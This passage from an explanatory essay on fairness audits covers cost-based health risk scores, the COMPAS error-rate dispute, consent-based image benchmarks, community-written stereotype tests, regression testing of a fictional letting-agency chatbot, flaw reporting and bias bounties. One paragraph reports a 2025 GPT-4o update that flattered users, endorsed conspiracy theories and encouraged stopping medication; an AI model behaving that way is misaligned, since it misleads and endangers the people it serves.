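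*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports simulations in which the same 15-point gap was detected in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating groups without a clear result as unresolved. The auditor can then collect more data or pool similar groups, and the operator can adopt protections that don't depend on statistical significance.

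Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, give three possible explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. They built artificial patient data with known disparities and deliberately broke their own audit tools. Their tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong variables, it found none of 48 causes and gave no warning. Because the data were synthetic, these results are weak evidence about hospitals, but the three explanations apply to any audit that finds no disparity.

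### The health algorithm that predicted costs

The best argument for audits probably comes from the US health care program that ranked patients by predicted cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and what later happened to the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

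Health systems use the scores to choose patients for care management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and a doctor decided for those between the 55th and 97th. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015.

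The first comparison was between Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

A check of the algorithm's risk scores against costs found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of predicted risk, care cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The algorithm predicted costs well, and it didn't use race as an input. The problem was that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients received less of it.

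To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected selection, replacing the healthiest white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from hindsight about who was actually sick, so a real program would find it hard to match. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different quantity:

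| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A health system that switches from predicting cost to predicting illness gets better at finding sick patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones. Doctors' judgement didn't make up for the original choice to predict cost. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

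The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the paper describes the wider rollout only as a goal, so it doesn't report how many patients eventually got more care.

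No single patient could have reported this bias, because finding it took the algorithm's scores and the diagnoses of thousands of people. An audit that checked the predictions only against costs, which the algorithm was built to predict, would have missed it too.

### Two verdicts on COMPAS

The COMPAS dispute shows that auditors can also disagree about a system when they have the same data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched these to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their results for scores above "low" were:

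| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk score among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk score among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first two rows were ProPublica's evidence of bias. Northpointe, the developer, relied on comparisons like the third, in which a higher-risk score means about the same thing for both groups. This property is called predictive parity.

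Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. For any group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates, but the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffend is the same in both. Then the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders who got low scores.

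In this data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of the defendants a tool flagged as high risk reoffended, and the tool missed 40% of those who reoffended. Its false positive rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear in any tool of similar accuracy that satisfied Northpointe's standard.

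*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result for scores that estimate probabilities. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and likewise for people who don't. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those cases.

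*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error in ProPublica's data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected predictive values such as PPV but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't explain the racial gap that ProPublica reported.

Since a tool can rarely meet every standard at once, the auditor has to choose one, and the choice should depend on what the score is used for. A judge who wants to know what a high score means will care about PPV, while a defendant who won't reoffend will care about the false positive rate, which is the risk of being wrongly treated as dangerous. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's. Chouldechova similarly argues that when a high score brings a harsher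 penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment.

In health care a high score often brings help, so missed cases matter more than false alarms. For a tool that decides who gets support after leaving hospital, Roy and colleagues would prioritize the rate of missed cases, since a false alarm mostly wastes resources. Choosing a metric this way won't end every dispute, but an auditor who states the reason before running the test can't be accused of picking the metric that gave the preferred answer.

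### Are audits theatre?

The health algorithm has also been used to argue against audits. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) object that auditors usually arrive after an institution has chosen the system's goal, and may then certify an unequal policy with impressive documentation. They call this "bias laundering", and it can happen without anyone concealing anything: a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, the auditor measures performance against that target, and the audit gives the original choice authority in the public's eyes.

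They want auditors to ask four further questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, the health algorithm's developer would have had to justify using cost as a measure of need.

*Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts) argues that an audit firm paid by the operator has a reason to pick metrics the operator can pass. Good average results can also hide failures for subgroups defined by more than one trait. Once the system has passed, the operator can cite the audit against later critics, and regulators may not investigate further.

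The post's evidence is weaker than its argument. It claims that the developer of what appears to be the same health algorithm responded by removing race from the inputs. But race was never an input, and the developer instead tested a new prediction target. Still, the concern about who pays the auditor doesn't depend on that example.

The health case is good evidence against the charge that auditors can't question a system's purpose, because an audit exposed the system's wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had data on patients' health and were free to choose their own standard. They also had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. An auditor hired to check a system against its stated target may have none of these advantages.

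The critics' proposals also depend on measurement. Ragnedda and Ruiu call existing audit mechanisms necessary. *Fairness Audits as Theater* suggests quarterly re-audits and a written justification whenever one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than other groups'. An operator can't apply that rule without an audit.

Some auditors accept much of the criticism. Birhane, Raji and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, consultancies and others. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, such as a redesign or a recall. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for explicit criteria and continued monitoring after release, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a single old certificate.

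The criticism that audits are theatre is strongest when the operator chooses the goal, the metric, the auditor and what to publish. It is weaker when an independent auditor publishes the method and states which groups were too small to assess. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring tools, so the wording of a passing result has practical consequences. A company can deflect criticism much more easily with a finding of "fair" than with one of "no gap above ten points in the six groups with at least 385 people".

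## The case for broader test data and benchmarks made with affected people

An audit that finds no large gap among six groups does not show how the system treats a seventh. An audit can find a failure only if its test includes the people affected, the situation in which the failure occurs and some measure of the harm, which all depend on what the designers thought to include. Advocates of broader test data would therefore rather widen the test than run the same one more often, and they want people who live with a bias to help write it.

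Suppose a face-analysis test contains 1,000 photos, 40 of which show darker-skinned women. A system that fails on ten of those 40 and gets the other 990 photos right scores 99%. If the test had no photos of darker-skinned women, the same system would score 100%.

Well-known test sets have had gaps like this. The best face-recognition systems reached 99.8% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 web photos. But *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) reports that 77% of the faces in that collection are male and 81% are lighter-skinned.

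### Groups, situations and harms

One way to broaden a test is to add groups of people it left out. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of legislators from six countries, has nearly equal shares of people with darker and lighter skin. But legislators are all adults, so the benchmark can't measure how a system handles children's faces.

A test can be broadened by adding situations, such as poor light or a person lying down. Adding people doesn't add situations if they all face the camera indoors, as most people do in two earlier datasets collected with consent.

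Broadening tests to cover more kinds of harm requires new measurements. An accuracy test may show that a system detects faces equally well across groups, but it can't reveal whether the same company's chatbot, asked what the person in a photo does for a living, answers "drug dealer" more often for some groups than others.

### A photo collection built on consent

Sony AI, Sony's research arm, tried to widen all three with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

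Data vendors recruited participants online. Each participant could submit up to ten photos of themselves, including old ones. Everyone shown signed a consent form except bystanders, whose images Sony painted over with software. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum.

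FHIBE's participants recorded their own age, pronouns, ancestry, skin tone, hair and pose, along with the weather and lighting. Many image collections instead rely on annotators to guess a person's race and gender from their face. FHIBE's annotators then marked 33 points on each body and outlined regions such as an arm or a piece of jewellery.

A developer runs a model on the photos, compares its errors across groups and looks for a recorded attribute that explains the gap. In Sony's tests of existing models, people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the best results, while people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the worst. The details varied a lot between models.

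Searching for the cause of a bias is more useful than the ranking. One face detector worked less well for people who use "he", and the detailed labels pointed to baldness as the cause. Three face-verification models, which check whether two photos show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more photos of women.

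Two benchmarks can also contradict each other. Models that detect people did better on lighter skin on FACET, an earlier collection, but better on darker skin on FHIBE. For one model, how much of the body was visible seemed to explain much of the difference. When Xiang and colleagues kept only photos in which most of the marked body points were visible, they found no significant gap between skin tones. This left fewer photos to compare, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. An auditor with only one of the two collections could have reported a bias in either direction, depending on which one they used.

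FHIBE also revealed harms that an accuracy test would miss. Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, what crime the person in a photo had committed. The model should have declined to name one. It gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. BLIP-2 is now an old model, so this result is better evidence that the test is useful than that current products are biased.

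FHIBE also has gaps. About 45% of its photos come from Africa and 4% from Europe. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists older people and lighter skin tones as under-represented. Participants had to pass an English test, and they couldn't live in mainland China or in four US states, including Illinois, probably because of privacy law. FHIBE contains 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, but the median combination has only nine photos, so an auditor who needs hundreds of people per group can't conclude much about most combinations.

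### IBM's million faces

IBM had tried to address the same problem in January 2019 with Diversity in Faces, a collection of almost a million photos from Flickr. Its reasons were close to Sony's. Merler and colleagues argued that systems trained on skewed data would be biased, and that age, gender and skin colour alone don't capture how faces differ. They described each face with ten coding schemes, covering features such as symmetry and the distances between parts of the face. Software estimated each person's age and gender.

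The Flickr photos IBM collected carried Creative Commons licences that allowed reuse. But Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reported that IBM had no express consent from the photographers or the people in the photos. IBM defended the collection as research meant to make facial recognition more accurate, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* quotes an NBC News reporter who found it "almost impossible" to get photos removed.

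Illinois residents sued IBM, FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google under the state's biometric privacy law. IBM and FaceFirst ended their cases by agreement. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that Microsoft and Amazon won because their conduct had too little connection with Illinois and they hadn't used the data to improve their products. Google settled on undisclosed terms after the plaintiffs amended their complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. The Microsoft and Amazon rulings didn't depend on whether a licence to copy a photo also covers measuring the face in it.

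### Writing a test with the people it is about

Sony let participants describe themselves but chose what to measure. Affected people helped make that choice for two language benchmarks. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for prejudice against LGBTQ+ people, and *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) collected stereotypes in 16 languages. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of *SHADES*, had supported removing Google's gorilla label.

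Felkner and colleagues recruited 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults through university mailing lists, community chat servers and social media. SHADES started with 20 people from a project to build an open multilingual language model and grew to 43 native and fluent speakers, with at least two working on each language.

The next step was to collect the stereotypes. Respondents to the WinoQueer survey described in their own words the stereotypes about their gender or sexuality that had harmed them. SHADES contributors wrote down as many stereotypes as they could think of from places where they had lived.

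Felkner and colleagues then read the answers and extracted 182 phrases. They combined these with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and nine identity labels. They matched each sentence with a copy about straight or cisgender people, so "LGBTQ people are sinful" is paired with "Heterosexual people are sinful". This produced 45,540 pairs.

Swapping one word in a sentence is harder in other languages than in English. In French, changing "women" to "men" in "women are nice" also changes the ending of "nice". The SHADES contributors therefore wrote contrasting sentences by hand, and some later built templates that record the grammar each blank requires.

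The SHADES contributors validated each stereotype by translating it through English into the other languages and marking whether people recognise it in the regions they know. They marked "Kids are pure at heart", originally a Hindi entry, as recognised in more than 30 regions. The finished set has 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. For WinoQueer, Felkner and colleagues had people rather than software write and audit the items.

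Scoring uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to words. For each sentence in a pair, WinoQueer adds up the log probabilities of the words that both sentences share, given the other words the model can see:

score = Σ log P(shared word | visible words)

If the stereotype gets the higher score, the pair counts as biased. The benchmark result is the percentage of biased pairs, so 50 means no preference.

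SHADES compares the parts in which two sentences differ:

bias = log P(S | B) / |S| − log P(C | B) / |C|

B is the opening that both sentences share, S is the rest of the stereotype sentence and C is the rest of the contrasting sentence. |S| and |C| are the lengths of S and C in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. Dividing by length keeps an ending from seeming less likely just because it is longer. If the averages are −2.0 for the stereotype and −2.4 for the contrast, the bias is 0.4 in favour of the stereotype.

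### What earlier benchmarks had missed

The 20 models that Felkner and colleagues tested had an average WinoQueer score of 66.5, meaning they rated the stereotypical sentence as more likely in about two-thirds of pairs. Some earlier benchmarks had treated being queer as a single attribute, and others had assumed that the same stereotypes harm everyone in the community. The subgroup results show that these approaches can hide large differences. One version of BERT, an early Google language model, scored 64 overall, but 92 on stereotypes about transgender people and 27 on those about pansexual people. On average, the models scored worst on stereotypes about asexual people, at 76.

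There is also some evidence that authorship matters. Felkner and colleagues trained 16 of the models further on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues, and separately on tweets that they treat as the community's own words. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. The tweet average is close to the ideal of 50 partly because half of the 16 models had dropped below 50, one of them to 37, and had started to favour the versions about straight and cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly defined what a score below 50 means.

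SHADES mostly addressed a gap in the languages and cultures that bias tests covered. Early tests in other languages often translated stereotypes from English, whether or not people in the new culture held them. Mitchell and colleagues found gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared across regions. Models from both the Qwen2 family, developed mainly in China and Singapore, and the American Llama 3 family strongly favoured "nail polish is for girls" in English.

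Mitchell and colleagues also asked five chat models whether they recognised or agreed with the stereotypes. The models consistently failed to give meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, which an English-only audit would have missed. When the researchers gave models ordinary tasks such as writing an essay, some stereotypes, including those about nationality and those that aren't clearly negative, led to more stereotyping. A filter for insults would probably let many of these through.

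### Asking the public what matters

A broad enough test finds more problems than anyone can investigate, so someone has to set priorities. In November 2026, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* reported the results of asking the public to set them.

The researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey, whose categories range from shopping to childcare. GPT-5.4 wrote scenarios with two reasonable options, then chose between them as 20 different characters from each group. The resulting atlas contains 506 scenarios in which choices differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character with other views did. In another, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one.

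These 506 cases don't show how common such biases are, because the researchers were searching for them. If a scenario produced no significant gap, they could have it rewritten up to three times. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of four attempts, even an unbiased model could have produced up to about 150 cases from the 804 combinations of activity and trait. Most of the cases are probably real, though, because when the researchers reran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices came out in the same order more than 92% of the time on each model.

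Next, 500 US adults compared these 306 cases two at a time and picked the one that deserved review first, making 8,010 choices. The size of the disparity correlated only weakly with priority (0.04 for race, 0.06 for gender identity and 0.26 for political ideology). Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every character in a group chose the same thing. When different participants compared the same two cases, they made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

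Some participants dismissed a disparity because they believed the stereotype. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic. Gender identity cases got the lowest priority overall, and the name tags ranked 276th out of 306.

The participants were members of the general public, not people chosen because a case concerned them. Their choices therefore support the researchers' recommendation to recruit affected people deliberately. But people may not be critical of how their own group is portrayed, as when one participant accepted a portrayal with the remark "us Conservatives are patient".

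### Are the test items any good?

Some benchmark items don't measure what they appear to. In one WinoQueer sentence, no one likes cisgender people "because they are faking their identity". A model may give this sentence a low probability because people don't make that accusation. Comparing it with the paired sentence about transgender people then measures whether the model has learned the stereotype at least as much as whether it would repeat it. In SHADES, "Thinness is regarded as a beauty standard" accurately describes a social norm, so a high probability isn't necessarily a fault. Scoring can also go wrong. Felkner and colleagues had to correct their published figures because of a bug in their code, although the general findings held.

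Other researchers can inspect a published benchmark and drop the items that don't suit their purpose. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) needed sentences that name the group first and still make sense with another group in its place. Only 194 of the 304 stereotypes in the SHADES benchmark qualified in English, and 158 in Chinese. The rest weren't faulty, but excluding them left a much smaller set.

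Open-ended tests don't use sentence pairs. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models write stories in ten languages and looked for associations between groups and traits. All of its human raters were in the UK, however, so they represented far fewer cultures than the test covered.

### Who speaks for a group?

Adding people to a test can also exploit them. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that attempts to increase representation can lead to tokenism. They cite a startup that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect face data from millions of citizens without asking them. Balancing a test across groups can also put privacy at risk. In the celebrity photo test that Raji and colleagues built, an image from the Black subgroup was twice as likely to be included as one from the white subgroup. Being in the test data also doesn't give people a chance to reject a product,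 and Raji and colleagues argue that some products, such as software that classifies people by gender, can harm transgender people even when the results are accurate.

Paying people and getting their consent, as FHIBE did, addresses concerns about exploitation better than concerns about tokenism. SHADES went further by naming all its contributors as authors and letting them decide by consensus what counted as a stereotype. Even so, a few speakers can't represent everyone who shares their language, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that minorities within a region may hold or face different stereotypes. WinoQueer's respondents were mostly American and disproportionately young, and included too few Black, Hispanic and Native American people.

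Disagreement within a group is less of a problem for a test than for a vote, because a stereotype that has harmed a tenth of the group belongs in the test even if the rest have never encountered it. A benchmark can also record the disagreement. SHADES lists the regions where people recognise each stereotype, and FHIBE publishes annotators' individual answers instead of an average.

### Privacy and cost

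Consent doesn't remove every privacy risk. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that Sony's FHIBE benchmark can't guarantee anonymity, since it publishes people's faces. Some people may also have submitted photos of somebody else. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then sampled 400 of the remaining people and found photos of 14 of them online, which suggests that about 3.5% of those remaining were suspicious too. Xiang and colleagues suspect that higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups may have attracted fraud.

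Letting people withdraw also makes a benchmark less consistent, as Raji and colleagues point out, so a model's score could change even if the model hasn't. Sony promises to replace withdrawn photos and preserve the collection's diversity as far as possible, which should limit the problem.

All this is expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 submitted photos, or $10.75 each, but it published only 10,318 of them. With another $450,000 or so for quality checks, legal services and a data platform, the cost comes to about $74 per published photo. That doesn't include the cost of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time.

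A shared benchmark spreads this cost, and FHIBE is free to use. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* argues that some developers have not checked for bias because they lacked responsibly collected data. For text, language models can help draft the benchmark. In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024) had language models generate candidate stereotypes and people in 23 regions check them. They collected more than 25,000 stereotypes in 20 languages, compared with 304 in SHADES. But their set covers only stereotypes about nationality and region, and people who check a model's suggestions may not think of stereotypes it left out.

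### When the test leaks

A public benchmark can end up in training data, after which a model may do well on the test without becoming any fairer. Raji and colleagues considered this inevitable for their celebrity test because its source photos are on the web, though they were making a prediction and had not measured it.

FHIBE's licence forbids training on the photos, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. SHADES also bans training, and users must agree to its terms before downloading it. The rules are stricter for languages with few other datasets, where machine-generated stereotypes would make up a larger share of the available text. These restrictions depend on users' honesty, and outsiders usually can't see what a company trained on. An auditor can use the SHADES templates to write new sentences, but a model trained on the originals may recognise the pattern. Keeping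 some items secret gives better protection, but then outside researchers and the affected communities can't check those items for mistakes.

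## The case for turning each report into a permanent test

A bias report often describes a failure that no benchmark designer thought to test for. An operator that fixes the failure and closes the report without adding a test loses that knowledge.

Advocates of permanent tests think each report should also lead to a search for similar failures that affect other people or arise in other situations. They also want each report to result in a regression test that every later version must pass. They see reports and audits as complementary, because reports show where to look for problems whose size audits can then measure.

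In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* uses the episode to show that users can find problems a company's own checks miss. The fault was flattery, not bias, but the same reasoning applies. Reversing the update ended the immediate problem, but keeping the users' conversations as tests would let OpenAI check whether the next update brings it back.

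### One report through the loop

Suppose a letting agency uses a chatbot, built on a rented language model, to answer enquiries about flats. Amina asks for a viewing, and the chatbot wants proof of income first. Her colleague Emily sends the same message and gets a viewing time straight away. Amina reports it. (The agency, the women and the numbers below are fictional.)

The agency first tries to reproduce the failure with the same model version and instructions. A language model's answers vary, so an engineer sends each woman's message 50 times. The chatbot demands proof of income from Amina 16 times and from Emily 5 times, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

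The engineer then writes related tests. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes eleven ways to vary a test message, such as removing details that reveal someone's group, paraphrasing, and changing the context. *GenFair* (2025) includes a variation that replaces every sensitive detail with a comparable one and changes nothing else. As in a paired test, the engineer doesn't need to know the ideal answer to an enquiry, just that two enquirers who differ only in name should get the same treatment.

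For the agency, the engineer combines ten names from each of four backgrounds with five wordings and five flats, which makes 1,000 messages, or 250 per background. One wording is in Nigerian English and another contains mistakes an English learner might make. The names turn out to affect the results a lot and the wording only a little.

Similar biases can also appear in tasks that seem unrelated to the original report. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, 20 of the scenarios offered a choice between a formal channel, such as an online portal, and an informal one, such as a text message. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. The engineer should therefore also test repair requests and deposit disputes.

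The table shows how often the chatbot demands proof of income before offering a viewing.

| Enquirers | Original instruction | First repair | Second repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English names | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Polish names | 22% | 11% | 1% |
| Pakistani names | 28% | 9% | 2% |
| Nigerian names | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Pensioners | 11% | 46% | 2% |

These are rates for invented messages, so the agency needs its own records to work out how many people the problem affects. If 1,000 people with Nigerian names write each month, a gap of 20 percentage points means about 200 extra demands a month.

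The engineer finds a likely cause in the system prompt, which tells the chatbot to ask for proof of income from anyone who may lack a British credit history. The model has been guessing who that is from their names. When the engineer deletes the line and reruns the messages, the gap nearly disappears, which confirms that the line was the cause.

The agency still wants to check incomes, so it tries telling the chatbot to ask for proof of income from anyone who doesn't mention a job. Amina's message and the versions of it with other names all mention one, so the gap between names disappears. But the engineer also checks other groups and finds that the chatbot now asks almost half of pensioners for proof. In the second fix, the chatbot books the viewing first and asks everyone for proof afterwards.

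Finally, the agency keeps Amina's message, the related messages and the pensioners' messages. It keeps the last set because it caused that failure while fixing another.

### When does a version pass?

In ordinary software, a regression test has one right answer, and a single failure is enough to stop a release. This works badly for a language model. Before the repair, the chatbot mistreated Amina about a third of the time, so a test that sent her message once would have passed about two times in three, even with nothing fixed.

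Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied a toxicity detector built on a rented language model. Suppliers often make unannounced updates to such models, which could worsen the detector's performance. Ma and colleagues concluded that developers need a different kind of regression test. As *CASPER* (2026) summarises their proposal, each test should use a slice, which is a set of related cases on which the model ought to perform uniformly. A single case is too noisy, and an average over the whole collection can hide a large drop for one group. The 250 messages with Nigerian names would make a reasonable slice.

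Even a slice produces false alarms. If the true rate is 2% for everyone, two sets of 250 messages will differ by 2.5 points or more in roughly one run in 25. An operator with 500 such comparisons would get about 20 false alarms with every release. The operator could rerun each failed comparison on fresh messages and block the release only if the gap appears again. That would leave about one false alarm, but it would also miss more gaps that are real but small.

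*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of high-value test cases, including bias tests and previously observed failures. The operator reruns the set after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, and after major updates to those documents. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but the operator checks for broken constraints, such as a worse score on a bias measure, and then accepts the new version or goes back to the old one.

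Newer models aren't always less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared how stereotyped the people invented by five generations of OpenAI models were. For names, ethnicity and sexual orientation, bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. All five models are old now, but a developer who had tested only GPT-4o would often have underestimated the bias in its successors.

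### A standard form for flaws

The letting agency could reproduce Amina's failure because it knew which chatbot she had used and what she had typed. Many reports lack these details or go to a company that can't fix the problem.

In 2025 the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and others proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a workflow for submitting them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommended standard templates, along with legal protection for people who test systems in good faith and centres that forward tagged reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

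*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms ask for the model's name and little else. The paper found little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Someone who wants every affected company to know has to fill in a separate form for each.

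FLARE-AI, their replacement, is an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It turns the answers into a file that other software can read, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and incident databases receive it. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Adoption has been modest so far. When the form launched on July 1, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Several others had committed to connecting their systems. The form's creators leave it to future research to determine whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

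Standard fields also let an operator count reports, which helps it decide which ones to take through the whole loop first. Dai and colleagues replayed reports of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination in the order they arrived. Their method checked 29 groups defined by age and sex and flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how strict it was. They also wanted to check race and ethnicity, but the reports didn't record either. If a flaw form leaves out a trait, nobody can count the reports by that trait later.

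### A bounty that repairs the model

The letting agency needed an engineer to find the cause and design the repair, but for some systems software can do this. A bias bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for demonstrating bias. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes one in which every valid finding automatically becomes a repair. In Twitter's week-long bounty in 2021, by contrast, a jury picked five winners from more than 30 entries and shared out $7,000 (Kayser-Bril, *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*).

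Their algorithm applies to systems that make predictions with right and wrong answers. A finder submits a rule g that determines whether a person belongs to some group, and a model h that the finder believes makes fewer errors on that group than the current model f. The group can be any that a program can recognise, from "women" to "self-employed people over 50".

Requiring a better model keeps out complaints that nobody could resolve. A face-recognition system does badly on blurry photos, for instance, but so would any other system. But the requirement is hard for ordinary users like Amina to meet. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that the operator could offer a tool for marking examples of a failure, and then train g and h for the people who use it.

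The operator checks the claim on a holdout set, a collection of cases with known answers that finders can't see. It calculates the gain:

gain = μ × Δ

Here μ is the group's share of all users and Δ is the drop in the group's error rate when h replaces f. If the gain reaches a minimum ε, the operator accepts the change. The system then uses h for everyone in the group and f for everyone else.

Each accepted change lowers the total error by exactly its gain, because it replaces predictions only for people in the group, where h makes fewer errors, and leaves everyone else's the same. If the group is 10% of users and h cuts its error from 30% to 15%, the total error falls by 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points.

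This also limits the number of changes. Total error can't start above 100% or fall below zero, so if every accepted change must reduce it by at least one percentage point, there can be at most 100 changes, or 30 if the starting error is 30%. The bounty's total cost is limited too, since an operator that starts at 30% error and pays $1,000 per point of real improvement will never pay more than $30,000.

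In practice, the operator can only estimate the gain, because the holdout set is a sample. The algorithm accepts a change if the measured gain is at least three-quarters of ε. If each measurement is within a quarter of ε of the true gain, every accepted change gains at least half of ε, and no rejected change would have gained more than ε. Since accepted changes may now gain only half as much, the limits double to 200 accepted changes in general, or 60 if the starting error is 30%.

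### Protecting the groups that came first

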